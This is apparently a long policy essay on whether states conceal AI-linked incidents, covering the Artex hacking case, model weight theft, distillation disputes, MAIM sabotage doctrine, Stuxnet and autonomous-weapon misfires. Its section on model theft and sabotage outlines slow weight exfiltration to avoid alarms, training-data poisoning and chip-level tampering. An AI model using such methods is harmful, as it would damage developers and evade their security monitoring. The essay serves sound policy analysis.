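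In the most recent case, the New York Times reported in November 2026 that the CIA and other spy agencies had found a breach in an intelligence system, with early signs pointing to China. On December 4 it reported that officials were more confident, and now thought that hackers tied to China were most likely behind several breaches and had used an AI hacking tool called Artex. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the story and adds that the same hackers had probably reached the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. The Times could not tell how significant the breaches were.

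A Chinese engineer released Artex in the summer as a defensive tool, and hackers adapted it. Microsoft has said that Chinese state-aligned groups, including Salt Typhoon, use it. The tool's origin is weak evidence of who used it in a given attack, because copies are still circulating that others can run. But outsiders again held some of the evidence. SpyCloud, a Texas security firm, gave the Times its research on a server that the hackers appeared to have rented.

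Officials spoke to the New York Times, but their institutions did not comment. The White House, the FBI and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to questions, and the US cyber defence agency, CISA, declined to comment, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Failing to respond on the day of a story means little, but a month after the first report, the accusation against China was still coming from officials talking to reporters.

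The reaction in Congress was not especially hawkish. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the news "a call to action" and asked the administration to rebuild CISA, which has lost many of its staff. Thompson is one legislator and spoke within hours of the story, but he wanted better defences, whereas the leaders Carson describes fear demands for revenge.

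### Why the punishment has been light

Little about the operations that we know of stayed hidden for long. Several of the larger intrusions drew no visible penalty, and officials have had more ordinary reasons for this than fear of war. Trade is the best documented reason. Trump's remark suggests that a government also finds it awkward to punish spying that it does itself. Washington may also lack people to organise a response. Axios reported that CISA had lost more than a third of its staff in 2025, and the agency has gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed leader.

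The American government has acted publicly against Chinese hackers. On August 26, 2026, the Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms, which it attributed to a contractor group called QTFY. According to Lee, the clients of QTFY's employer included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The department listed NASA and the Senate among the targets. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation the next day, but the two governments still agreed in September on their channel for AI incidents. QTFY had built its scanning platform years before AI agents could do such work, so the case is only indirect evidence about AI. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Washington stays silent because it thinks any public attribution is dangerous.

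Companies have their own reasons for disclosing operations. Anthropic said it had a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services, according to a report carried by WDBO, an Orlando radio station. The company was also planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, so investors may have been among the intended readers of its disclosure. Accusing Chinese competitors of copying its models also supports Anthropic's case for restrictions on those competitors. These motives don't make the accusations false, but they do mean that the public hears mostly about operations that someone benefited from exposing.

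Beijing has never publicly admitted to any of these operations, so defenders of silence can still argue that its denials may make it easier for American leaders to let the operations pass. The US-China cases cannot rule this out, because there is no comparable case in which Beijing openly took credit for an attack. But American voters have known about Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon for years, so it is doubtful that secrecy from the public explains much of Washington's restraint.

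Governments may get more chances to keep quiet about AI-enabled attacks. Chinese models are becoming more popular with hackers because they are cheap and have weaker safeguards, according to Lee. Attacks that use them are also harder to trace, because the companies behind them do not report on criminal uses of their products. If hackers download a model and run it on their own machines, no developer monitors its use. Anthropic could expose the 2025 campaign because the hackers used its servers. In a similar campaign run on a downloaded model, the first to notice might be an intelligence agency, which could decide whether to tell anyone. However, Joe Lin, who runs an American offensive cyber firm, says that hackers using tools like Artex give up stealth for speed, and an easily detected attack on dozens of organisations leaves many victims who could disclose it.

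## Would the theft or sabotage of an AI model be kept quiet?

Most of the hacking described so far was discovered because victims or the companies around them found traces of it. Copying or tampering with an AI model may leave fewer traces, and a developer that finds some may have more to lose by disclosing the attack. The developer's choices depend on whether the attacker stole the weights, distilled the model or sabotaged its training.

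### What the victim can detect, prove and undo

Stealing a model's weights means copying a very large file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could move it out in a little over two hours, which might set off an alarm. At a hundredth of that speed, the copying would take about nine days and be easier to miss among the company's ordinary traffic. If the developer does catch it, the records may prove that someone took the file, but not that the thief was working for a government. The developer also cannot undo the theft. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers, and copies spread beyond anyone's control.

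Distillation is a way to copy a model without breaking in. The copier asks the model a great many questions, usually through many accounts, and trains another model on the answers. The developer logs every question, so it can spot accounts that behave alike and ban them, though the copier keeps the answers it already has. Proving that a rival model was improperly distilled is harder. Just Security, a website on law and national security, notes that distillation is well established and often legitimate; developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. A Chinese model calling itself Claude proves little, because it could have learned to do so from the large amount of Claude's text on the internet.

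A saboteur might slip bad examples into the training data, or alter the software so that the chips make small arithmetic errors. The developer then sees a model that learns more slowly than expected, which also happens when hardware fails or an engineer makes a mistake. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so they can return to an earlier copy if they know when the tampering began. If it began on day 30 and the engineers find out on day 90, they can go back to the copy from day 29 and lose 61 days of work. If they can't tell when it began, they may have to start again and lose all 90.

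A developer is therefore much more likely to have something to announce after distillation than after theft or sabotage.

### What the company, its government and the thief want

A company whose model weights are stolen has reason to keep quiet, because it has lost what investors value it for and customers will wonder whether their own data was taken too. OpenAI kept quiet about a lesser theft. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. Executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

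Companies with publicly traded shares have less freedom to keep an incident quiet. Since December 2023, American rules have required them to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The attorney general can delay the report if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

The government may want to keep a theft quiet to hide its own weakness. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A confirmed theft would support that criticism. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that companies may need government help to stop determined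 states from stealing model weights, so the public could reasonably blame both the company and the government for a theft.

Officials may also depend on the stolen model. In 2026 the National Security Agency was testing whether Anthropic's Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks, according to current and former officials cited in *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a news report republished by ChinaTechNews. Senior NSA officials also argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos. If China stole a model like that, the agency would have good reason not to reveal how much it relied on the model or how soon it had noticed the theft.

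But other officials might want publicity, because a theft would strengthen the case for export controls or for closer government supervision of AI companies. The company would then be the one that wanted the theft kept quiet. Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggest how poorly a company and the government could cooperate. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons software by September 1, and within a month it told them to disregard the order for now. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was feuding publicly with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over limits on military use. A company in that position might announce a theft itself because it feared that officials would leak the news first as proof of the company's carelessness.

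A thief wants to keep using the weights it stole, and exposure cannot stop anyone from running them. Exposure can stop distillation, because the developer bans the accounts, so publicity protects the victim of a theft less than it protects the victim of distillation. The thief would also prefer silence, since publicity might lead to sanctions and would cast suspicion on its own AI companies. A theft of weights is therefore one of the likelier cases in which both sides would want to keep quiet. However, their reasons would be mostly commercial and bureaucratic, and need not include the fear of a larger war that Carson describes.

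### Has a state stolen a frontier model?

No government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The best-known criminal case instead concerns files about the chips and data centres that Google uses for AI. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for stealing them.

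*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated," meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has sources inside them. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, accuses Chinese developers of directly stealing American AI technology with help from the party's security services. But a spy inside a lab may never get access to the model weights, and neither claim is a confirmed case of model theft.

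Theft is plausible. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that many AI developers are relatively new companies with little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage, and that their business often depends on giving access to enormous numbers of people. We can infer little about how often theft occurs from the lack of a public case, because there would also be none if no state had succeeded, if states had succeeded without the victims noticing, or if the victims had noticed and said nothing.

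A government can also warn of a weakness in general terms and keep the details private. Perrigo writes in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that one report on these dangers circulated in full inside the White House, while the public got a redacted version.

### The distillation dispute

By contrast, three major American developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had publicly reported distillation by May 2026, according to CSIS. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a legitimate heavy user could easily exceed, so the accusation depends on how the accounts behaved together.

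Chinese developers have a motive to train on a better model's answers, because it saves some of the money they would otherwise spend on development. In testimony to a House committee, Chan said they are short of computing power because of American chip controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

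The US government made its own accusations. World Prime Post quotes a White House memo of April 23, 2026, in which the science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The website tends to dramatize, so the exact wording deserves some caution, but CSIS also wrote in May that Washington had recently accused China of distillation. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA jointly warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, according to *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026). *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the agencies were accusing AI companies based in China, which leaves Beijing some room to deny involvement.

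Chinese state media have questioned the accusers' motives. People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) describes the "China AI threat" as hype and points to a secretly funded influence campaign by a group linked to American technology investors, including OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. The article addresses American fears of Chinese AI in general and does not rebut the evidence on distillation. The headline of China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), published the following month, was sharper. At the end of August, China rebuked Anthropic and set terms for its AI dialogue with Washington, according to a Bloomberg headline in a Hoover Institution news digest.

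Distillation lies well outside Carson's theory, so the theory gives little reason to expect Washington to keep it quiet. Distillation kills nobody and happens through a commercial service, and no local war is under way that could spread. Few voters will demand a military response to a company in Hangzhou querying Claude on a large scale. Publicity also tells other developers what to look for, and it may persuade Congress to act.

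Admitting that their models were distilled is hardly embarrassing for the accusers, and it also supports policies they want. Anthropic warned in a May paper that the United States could lose its lead within 12 to 24 months without stronger chip controls and model protections, according to OECD's *Anthropic Warns of AI Risks in US-China Competition*. Just Security argues for government action for a reason that does not depend on company profits, that the copied abilities may end up in Chinese military and intelligence systems.

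Despite the accusations, the two governments agreed on their incident channel in the same month as the agencies' warning. Washington has also held back when it had something to lose, as when it paused the Salt Typhoon sanctions. The distillation dispute is therefore decent evidence that governments will publicise the copying of models when doing so is useful and does them little harm, but poor evidence about whether they would publicise the theft of weights, since the victim would have to admit to a break-in and could not get the model back.

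### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains their forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every strategically important field. Washington policy circles had already taken up the idea that whoever built it first would seize lasting dominance, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

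A state that sees its rival racing ahead would step in before the rival finishes. It might start by secretly sabotaging a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If each side knows the other can do this, neither should start the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this already roughly describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that states tell each other clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some transparency into what happens there.

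Secrecy makes sabotage much less effective as a deterrent. Suppose state A secretly ruins state B's training run. If A hides the sabotage well, B blames its own engineers, learns nothing about A's abilities and tries again. A has gained time but has not deterred B. If A instead announces what it did, B learns that its projects are vulnerable, but the public humiliation gives B's leaders a reason to retaliate.

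Deterrence requires only that B's government know, so A could admit the sabotage in private and let B hide it from the public. Poznansky and Perkoski make a similar point about coercion, that a state can show its victim what it can do without telling anyone else. But the admission would also lead B to look for the tampering and close the way in, so A may lose its best access to make the threat believable. And if B's developer is a private American company, hundreds of engineers may know about the ruined training run before any official does.

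A could also advertise a general ability to sabotage AI projects but deny each specific act. B would then have reason to suspect A whenever a training run failed, even if the cause was a bug. During a crisis over Taiwan, B might mistake an engineer's error for the start of an attack.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, also questioned the nuclear comparison in 2025, because nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first to prevent something it fears. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in the online magazine AI Frontiers that states cannot reliably observe how close a rival is to superintelligence, so they could attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an account of a simulated American national security meeting, gives his argument some support.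 The participants had to judge whether technical claims about AI were true, both those implied by the timetable of a Chinese crash programme and those made by an American company seeking government support.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, argues that rivals can learn a good deal about each other's projects through espionage, that deterrence does not need perfect information, and that critics should compare MAIM with the available alternatives. This is a fair answer to Arnold, at least while AI companies remain easy to spy on. It is a weaker answer to the problem of secrecy, because A's good spies in B's labs tell A how the project is going but do not tell B whether A could stop it. If developers protect their weights better against theft, they also make their projects harder for a rival to watch or sabotage, and MAIM depends on rivals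 being able to do both.

### What happened with Stuxnet

The best-known act of covert sabotage against a strategic technology is Stuxnet, a malicious program that the United States and Israel reportedly built to damage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges.

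The New York Times reported in 2012 that the planners of the Stuxnet attack wanted the Iranians to blame bad parts or their own incompetence. This worked for a while. The Iranians came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people inside the plant to radio back what they saw. But a government that thinks it has bad instruments will buy better ones, and has no reason to give up enrichment.

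The program also spread to computers outside Natanz, and in June 2010 a small Belarusian security firm found it. That November President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that enemies had used software to cause problems, but said the problems had affected only a limited number of centrifuges. The American and Israeli governments never officially acknowledged the operation. Iran did not respond with military force. The US Justice Department later blamed Iranian hackers for attacks on the websites of American banks that began in late 2011, and these may have been partly revenge.

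Stuxnet gives Carson's argument some support. The attackers refused to comment, the victim played down the damage, and nobody went to war. But as with the later cyberattacks, the limited damage may explain the restraint just as well. Stuxnet is also a discouraging precedent for MAIM, because it delayed Iran's uranium enrichment somewhat but did very little to deter it. Iran kept enriching both before and after it knew about the sabotage.

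AI sabotage might stay hidden for longer than Stuxnet did. International inspectors at Natanz could count the centrifuges that Iran removed, which let outsiders estimate the damage. No inspectors count failed training runs, and whether they could check chips and computing power is a separate question about verification. Outsiders found Stuxnet because it spread to other computers, which a tampered training run need not do.

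### Talk of extreme measures in August 2026

By late summer 2026, people in Washington were openly discussing much harsher measures than spoiling a training run. *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommends that Washington rehearse when and how it might intervene to keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level across a wide range of tasks. It also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

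The South China Morning Post reported on September 4 that Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, wanted the Pentagon and the NSA to assess what intelligence they would need to justify actions including military strikes on Chinese data centres, even before China had AGI. OECD's *AI Escapes Control in US, Sparks Security Fears*, an AI-written entry in an incident database, attributes warnings of this kind to "US officials." But Stokes is a former official, as the headline of Wilkins (2026) shows (*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). No serving official seems to have publicly proposed the strikes.

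An American think tank's proposal for military strikes on Chinese data centers drew criticism in both countries. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese-language news site, quotes the American arms analyst William Hartung, who warned that strikes could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. The commentary accepts that a think tank's report is not government policy, but argues that discussing strikes openly makes the atmosphere more hostile.

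Such talk does give a warning that covert sabotage does not, since Beijing now knows that some people in Washington are thinking about attacking its AI projects. But Beijing cannot tell from a think tank's report whether the American government would do it, and may prepare for the worst. Even by the report's account, the emergence of AGI might be neither distinct nor observable, in which case Washington could not say exactly what China must refrain from doing. Neither government could hide a missile strike on a data centre, so the most drastic form of MAIM would lack the secrecy that might keep a smaller act of sabotage from escalating.

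The advice to steal Chinese AGI is less alarming but bears more directly on whether thefts would be kept quiet. Stokes acknowledges that, for decades, American intelligence has not been organised to steal technological secrets. If that changed, Washington would have thefts of its own to hide, and Beijing might have to decide whether to admit that it had lost a model.

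## Does silence calm a crisis when an autonomous weapon misfires?

A ship's crew knows at once that it is under fire, whereas a developer may never learn that someone has copied its model. But the crew's government doesn't know whether anybody meant to attack. Carson's theory is about deliberate acts that governments then hide, and an autonomous weapon's misfire may not involve a deliberate act.

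Suppose an armed drone belonging to state B sinks one of state A's patrol boats near a disputed reef. B's leaders may first hear of the sinking from A. The drone may have been out of radio contact, and if it blew itself up in the attack, its records are gone. It may not even have malfunctioned. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by the defence researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, points out that an autonomous system can follow its programming and still do something its commander would never have wanted. The paper adds that a military cannot recall a drone it cannot reach. A second patrol boat could therefore be in danger while B's officials are still drafting a statement about the first.

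The sinking is also hard to hide. Wreckage floats, and sailors have families and phones. In January 2020 Iran denied for three days that it had shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, then admitted it after video of the missile spread around the world. A and B might both prefer to say little in public, but they could not hide a dozen deaths for long.

B can tell A that the machine did it, which may be true or an excuse. Governments have long been able to blame a reckless captain too, and Horowitz and Scharre accept that the problem is not new. B can put a captain on trial, but hardly anyone outside B can check what it says about its own software. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also notes that it is difficult to signal that an incident involving software really was an accident.

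### How much a prompt message tells the victim

A calculation with hypothetical numbers illustrates when a message from B would reassure A. Before hearing from B, A thinks there is a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. A expects prompt notice ("that was our drone, and we did not order this") after 80% of accidents, but also expects 30% of deliberate attackers to send the same message as a lie.

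Out of 1,000 such attacks, 300 would be deliberate and 700 accidental. The attacking state would give notice after 90 of the deliberate attacks and 560 of the accidents. If A receives notice, the chance that the attack was deliberate is 90 in 650, or about 14%. The attacking state would stay silent after the other 210 deliberate attacks and 140 accidents, so if A hears nothing, the chance rises to 210 in 350, or 60%.

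The result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| What A assumes | Chance of a deliberate attack after notice | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | 14% | 60% |
| Attackers send notice as often as the innocent do (80%) | 30% | 30% |
| Notice follows only 40% of accidents, because the owner often does not know what happened | 24% | 33% |
| The attack comes during a crisis, and A starts at 70% | 47% | 89% |

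If attackers claim a misfire as often as innocent states truthfully report one, the notice gives A no information and A's estimate stays at 30%. A message calms A only if attackers are less willing or less able than innocent states to send it.

The row in which notice follows only 40% of accidents matters most for autonomous weapons. If B often doesn't know what its own drones have done, its silence is weak evidence of guilt, and A should raise its estimate of the chance that B is guilty only from 30% to 33%. But A may not realise how little B knows. If it expects prompt notice from any innocent state, it will put the chance at 60% and may retaliate over an accident that B has not yet discovered.

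In the Korean War, Soviet efforts at secrecy showed Washington that Moscow wanted to keep the war limited. After a misfire, saying nothing to the rival sends the opposite signal. Public silence does not affect that signal, because the state whose weapon misfired can message its rival privately. The two governments could then still keep quiet in public, unless the wreckage reveals the incident.

### India's missile in Pakistan, 2022

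On the evening of March 9, 2022, an Indian BrahMos supersonic cruise missile with no warhead came down near the Pakistani city of Mian Channu. According to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement*, it was the first cruise missile from one nuclear-armed state to land in another. The BrahMos does not pick its own targets as an autonomous weapon does, but Pakistan still had to judge whether the launch was intentional, as it would if an autonomous weapon misfired.

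Pakistan's air force tracked the missile for about seven minutes, fewer than four of them over Pakistani territory. A Pakistani military spokesman gave the first public account of the flight at a news conference on March 10. India took 48 hours to confirm the launch, Kimball reported in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (2022). Its defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable," according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022).

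India apparently did not warn Pakistan in private either. BNN Bloomberg (2022) cited people familiar with the matter who said India had not used the hotline between the two armies' top commanders. A retired Indian officer disagreed in The Wire's *India Needs to Come Clean on Accidental Firing of Missile*, but the outlet could not confirm his view, and Pakistan's spokesman had mentioned no call. Pakistan's Press Information Department publicly asked India, among other questions, why it had not informed Pakistan immediately. Asking that in public would have been risky if Pakistan's generals had received a call.

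Indian officials may not have known at first where the missile had gone. Defence Minister Rajnath Singh told parliament on March 15 that "it was later learnt" that it had landed in Pakistan, but he did not say how much later (Rediff, 2022). Even so, any officials who knew of the accidental launch could have told Pakistan, which was within the missile's range.

Bloomberg's sources also said that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India, but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong. If this is right, Pakistan's own reading of the evidence calmed the situation, and India's silence did not help. Kimball notes that the missile hit no military target and killed nobody, and that relations were fairly calm at the time. A single unarmed missile looks like a mistake in a quiet month, but during a border clash it might have looked like the first of many,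 and Pakistan would have had only minutes to decide how to respond. Even an honest government that wanted to send a warning might not manage it in that time.

Publicity did not cause an escalation. CISAC's *Not much happened after India's accidental cruise missile launch into Pakistan* says that both sides projected calm afterwards, even though Pakistan had publicly announced the intrusion. This is weak evidence against the fear that an angry public will push leaders into retaliating, because no one had been killed and the most dangerous minutes had passed by the time of the news conference.

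India's explanation did not settle the question of intent. The Wire observed that neither the ministry's 75-word statement nor Singh's speech named the missile, the launch site or the armed service involved. Outsiders could not tell whether the missile came from Sirsa, as Pakistan's spokesman said, or Ambala, as Bloomberg's sources said. In August an Indian air force inquiry found that three officers had deviated from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them, according to Kadidal (2022). India had blamed a technical fault in March. The two accounts could both be partly true, since Bloomberg's sources had cited human and technical errors from the start. But when a state changes its explanation, a rival will be slower to believe the next one.

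Pakistan demanded a joint investigation, but India did not agree to one. Pakistan had told India's envoy that an internal inquiry was not enough because the missile had landed on Pakistani soil, according to *Indian official acceptance of "Accidental Firing" of Missile*, from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Kazmi, a Pakistani analyst, later argued that the launch was most likely deliberate.

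That conclusion seems too strong. Suppose that 40% of innocent states would open their records to the victim, and only 5% of attackers would. If the chance of a deliberate attack again starts at 30%, an offer to share the records would cut it to about 5%, but a refusal would raise it only to about 40%. Most innocent states would refuse too, because a rival could learn from the records how their missiles work. India's refusal is therefore poor evidence of guilt, though by refusing India gave up its best chance of being believed.

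A 2005 agreement requires India and Pakistan to give each other 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, but no such agreement covered cruise missiles, according to The Express Tribune's *BrahMos misadventure* (2022). CASS, a Pakistani research centre, cites a more relevant 1991 agreement that obliges both countries to report and investigate accidental airspace violations promptly. India apparently did not call Pakistan about the misfire, despite this duty and the hotline available to it. The Indian government later told a High Court that the misfire could have led to a warlike situation, according to the headline of The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

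### The collision off Hainan, 2001

On April 1, 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off Hainan, an island in southern China. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Both governments announced the collision within a day, and each blamed the other's pilot. Neither could have kept it secret for long, because one pilot was missing and an American plane was on a Chinese airfield.

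They had said much less about the months before. After the crew came home, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld disclosed that Chinese fighters had repeatedly flown dangerously close to American planes, and that Washington had protested in December 2000. Few of the public had heard about this. The case counts against private protest, the option that did best in the earlier decision model, because the close passes continued until somebody died. A public complaint might have failed too, but it would at least have warned people in both countries that such a collision was likely.

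In the first hours after the collision, American diplomats struggled to get Chinese officials to take their calls, just as the Chinese defence minister refused a call after the 2023 balloon incident. Washington did not know whether its crew was safe, and Beijing's silence did not reassure it. Neither side seems to have thought the other planned the collision, which helps explain why the dispute stayed diplomatic. The two governments argued about who was at fault and what the plane had been doing there.

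The two governments ended the standoff with a letter in which the American ambassador said that the United States was "very sorry" for the loss of Wang and for landing without verbal clearance. Beijing told its public that this was an apology, while Washington told its own that it was not. Both acknowledged the event but deliberately left responsibility vague. This fits Carson's idea that rivals help each other keep up appearances, but the two governments did so mainly through wording they had negotiated over many days, rather than through silence.

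### Collisions under the sea

Submarine collisions are the best evidence that rivals can hide an accident together. They happen out of sight, the crews are under orders not to talk, and neither navy wants to explain what its submarine was doing there.

In November 1969 the American submarine Gato, which was spying in the Barents Sea, hit the Soviet submarine K-19. Neither government told its public. The New York Times revealed the collision in 1975 and reported that the American captain's superiors had ordered him to write a false account of the patrol. If so, the collision was also hidden from people inside the American government, who could not have learned from it.

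In June 1970 another American submarine, the Tautog, collided with the Soviet K-108 in the North Pacific. Sherry Sontag and Christopher Drew describe in *Blind Man's Bluff* (1998) how the American crew heard what they took for the other submarine breaking up, and believed for about two decades that they had killed everyone aboard. K-108 had struggled home. The United States had told neither Moscow nor the public about the collision, even though it thought dozens of Soviet sailors had died.

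Neither collision led to a confrontation, as Carson would expect. But both Soviet submarines survived, so Moscow did not have to decide how to respond to a sinking. The loss of the Soviet submarine K-129 in 1968 is a less comforting case. The United States has denied any part in the loss, but some Russian officers believed for decades that an American submarine had rammed K-129. Washington had been so secretive about its submarines in general that its denial carried little weight.

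Undersea drones could bring back these conditions. If one state's autonomous submarine damages another's far from land, the two navies may be the only ones who know, and both may prefer to say nothing. But a drone has no captain who might survive a collision and report it. If it sinks with its records, its owner can't explain the loss and may suspect the rival of destroying it on purpose.

### Stray drones since 2023

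Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed drones that can strike targets independently have appeared in only a few cases in conflict zones. Most recent incidents that resemble a misfire therefore involve simpler drones, which follow a set route or a remote pilot's commands.

In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed in international waters. The Pentagon announced the collision the same day. Russia's defence ministry denied that its aircraft had touched the drone and blamed the drone itself, saying it had manoeuvred sharply and lost control. Two days later the Pentagon published video from the drone, which showed the fighter dumping fuel on it and passing extremely close. If the data link holds, the owner of an uncrewed aircraft may have a better record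 of an incident than any pilot could provide. No pilot had died, which also made it easier for Washington to let the matter rest.

The clearest recent test of an accident claim came on the night of September 9, 2025, when some 19 Russian drones entered Poland. NATO aircraft shot down several of them. Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland and offered to talk. Belarus, Russia's ally, said jamming had thrown the drones off course, and Poland's top general confirmed that Belarus had sent a warning during the night. President Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake.

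Prime Minister Donald Tusk flatly rejected that. The number of drones mattered more to the Poles than the messages did. One drone can easily lose its way, but it is harder to believe that 19 did so on the same night, unless one fault or one jammer affected them all. A software bug could likewise make many autonomous weapons in a fleet malfunction at once, and to the victim this will look very much like a coordinated attack.

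That night something also tore the roof off a house in the Polish village of Wyryki, and early coverage blamed a drone. A week later the newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that a missile from a Polish F-16 had hit the house after its guidance failed. Tusk replied that Russia was responsible for all the damage because it had sent the drones. That view is defensible, but the government had let the public believe for days that a drone had hit the house.

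Poland asked its NATO allies for formal consultations, and the alliance strengthened its air defences in the east but did not strike Russia. As in Pakistan, a publicly announced airspace violation led to protests and precautions.

AI can also cause an incident without controlling a weapon. In 2026, a chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship. If US forces had boarded the ship and someone had died, Washington would have had to persuade Beijing that it had relied on a chatbot's mistake, which would have sounded like a bad excuse despite being true.

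### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The 1972 agreement regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between the two navies and set up regular consultations, where they could raise complaints without making speeches about them. It also made private notification a routine duty by requiring each navy to give the other information about collisions through naval attachés. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a "quiet success" in the title of a 1985 article.

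Horowitz and Scharre propose an agreement under which states would adopt rules of the road for autonomous aircraft and vessels, tell each other about plans to deploy them in disputed areas, and let their militaries consult when questions arose, possibly over a hotline during an incident. The agreement would need written rules but need not be legally binding. They would like rules that nobody gains by breaking. For example, each state could declare that its drones will fire only if fired on first. If every state made and kept this pledge, no drone would fire first.

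Other proposals are to mark drones with paint, lights or radio signals that show how autonomous they are, and to keep them out of certain areas. But a state may mark its drones falsely, and the places where accidents are most dangerous are often disputed, so agreeing to keep drones out might look like giving up a claim.

The main objection is that nobody can tell from outside whether a drone is acting autonomously. Horowitz and Scharre answer that other states can still see what the drone does. If the rules require drones to keep a certain distance from ships, a state can use radar to check whether another state's drone complied, without seeing its source code. This is a good answer for everyday encounters, including the kind of close flying that preceded the Hainan collision.

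A rule about distances is much less help after a drone has fired. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by Thomas Shugart, lists a drone's position, movements, markings and, in some cases, weapons as things states could readily verify. They could not readily verify whether it was operating autonomously or by remote control, how its programmers had told it to respond to an attack, or even which state controlled it. The attacked state would need those last three facts to judge whether the machine had acted on its own. Its rival could sink a patrol boat by remote control and blame the software, and the rule would not expose the lie.

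Shugart recommends a way for states to signal that they have lost control of a drone, which could be more useful than any explanation afterwards. A state that has lost contact with an armed drone has every reason to warn nearby ships, while a state planning an attack would lose the element of surprise by doing so. Attackers would therefore send this warning less often than innocent states, so by the calculation above, A should believe it. The signal only works if B notices the problem in time, and a drone that has misidentified its target with high confidence may show no sign of a fault.

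Older agreements give reason for only modest hopes. Shugart finds that the 1972 agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions, but Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s. The United States and China have agreements on air and sea encounters, which their militaries discuss in regular maritime talks, but dangerous encounters have continued. Horowitz and Scharre note that submarines made the old rules for attacking merchant ships impractical in the First World War, because a submarine that surfaced to obey them put itself in danger. Drones might similarly make new rules obsolete.

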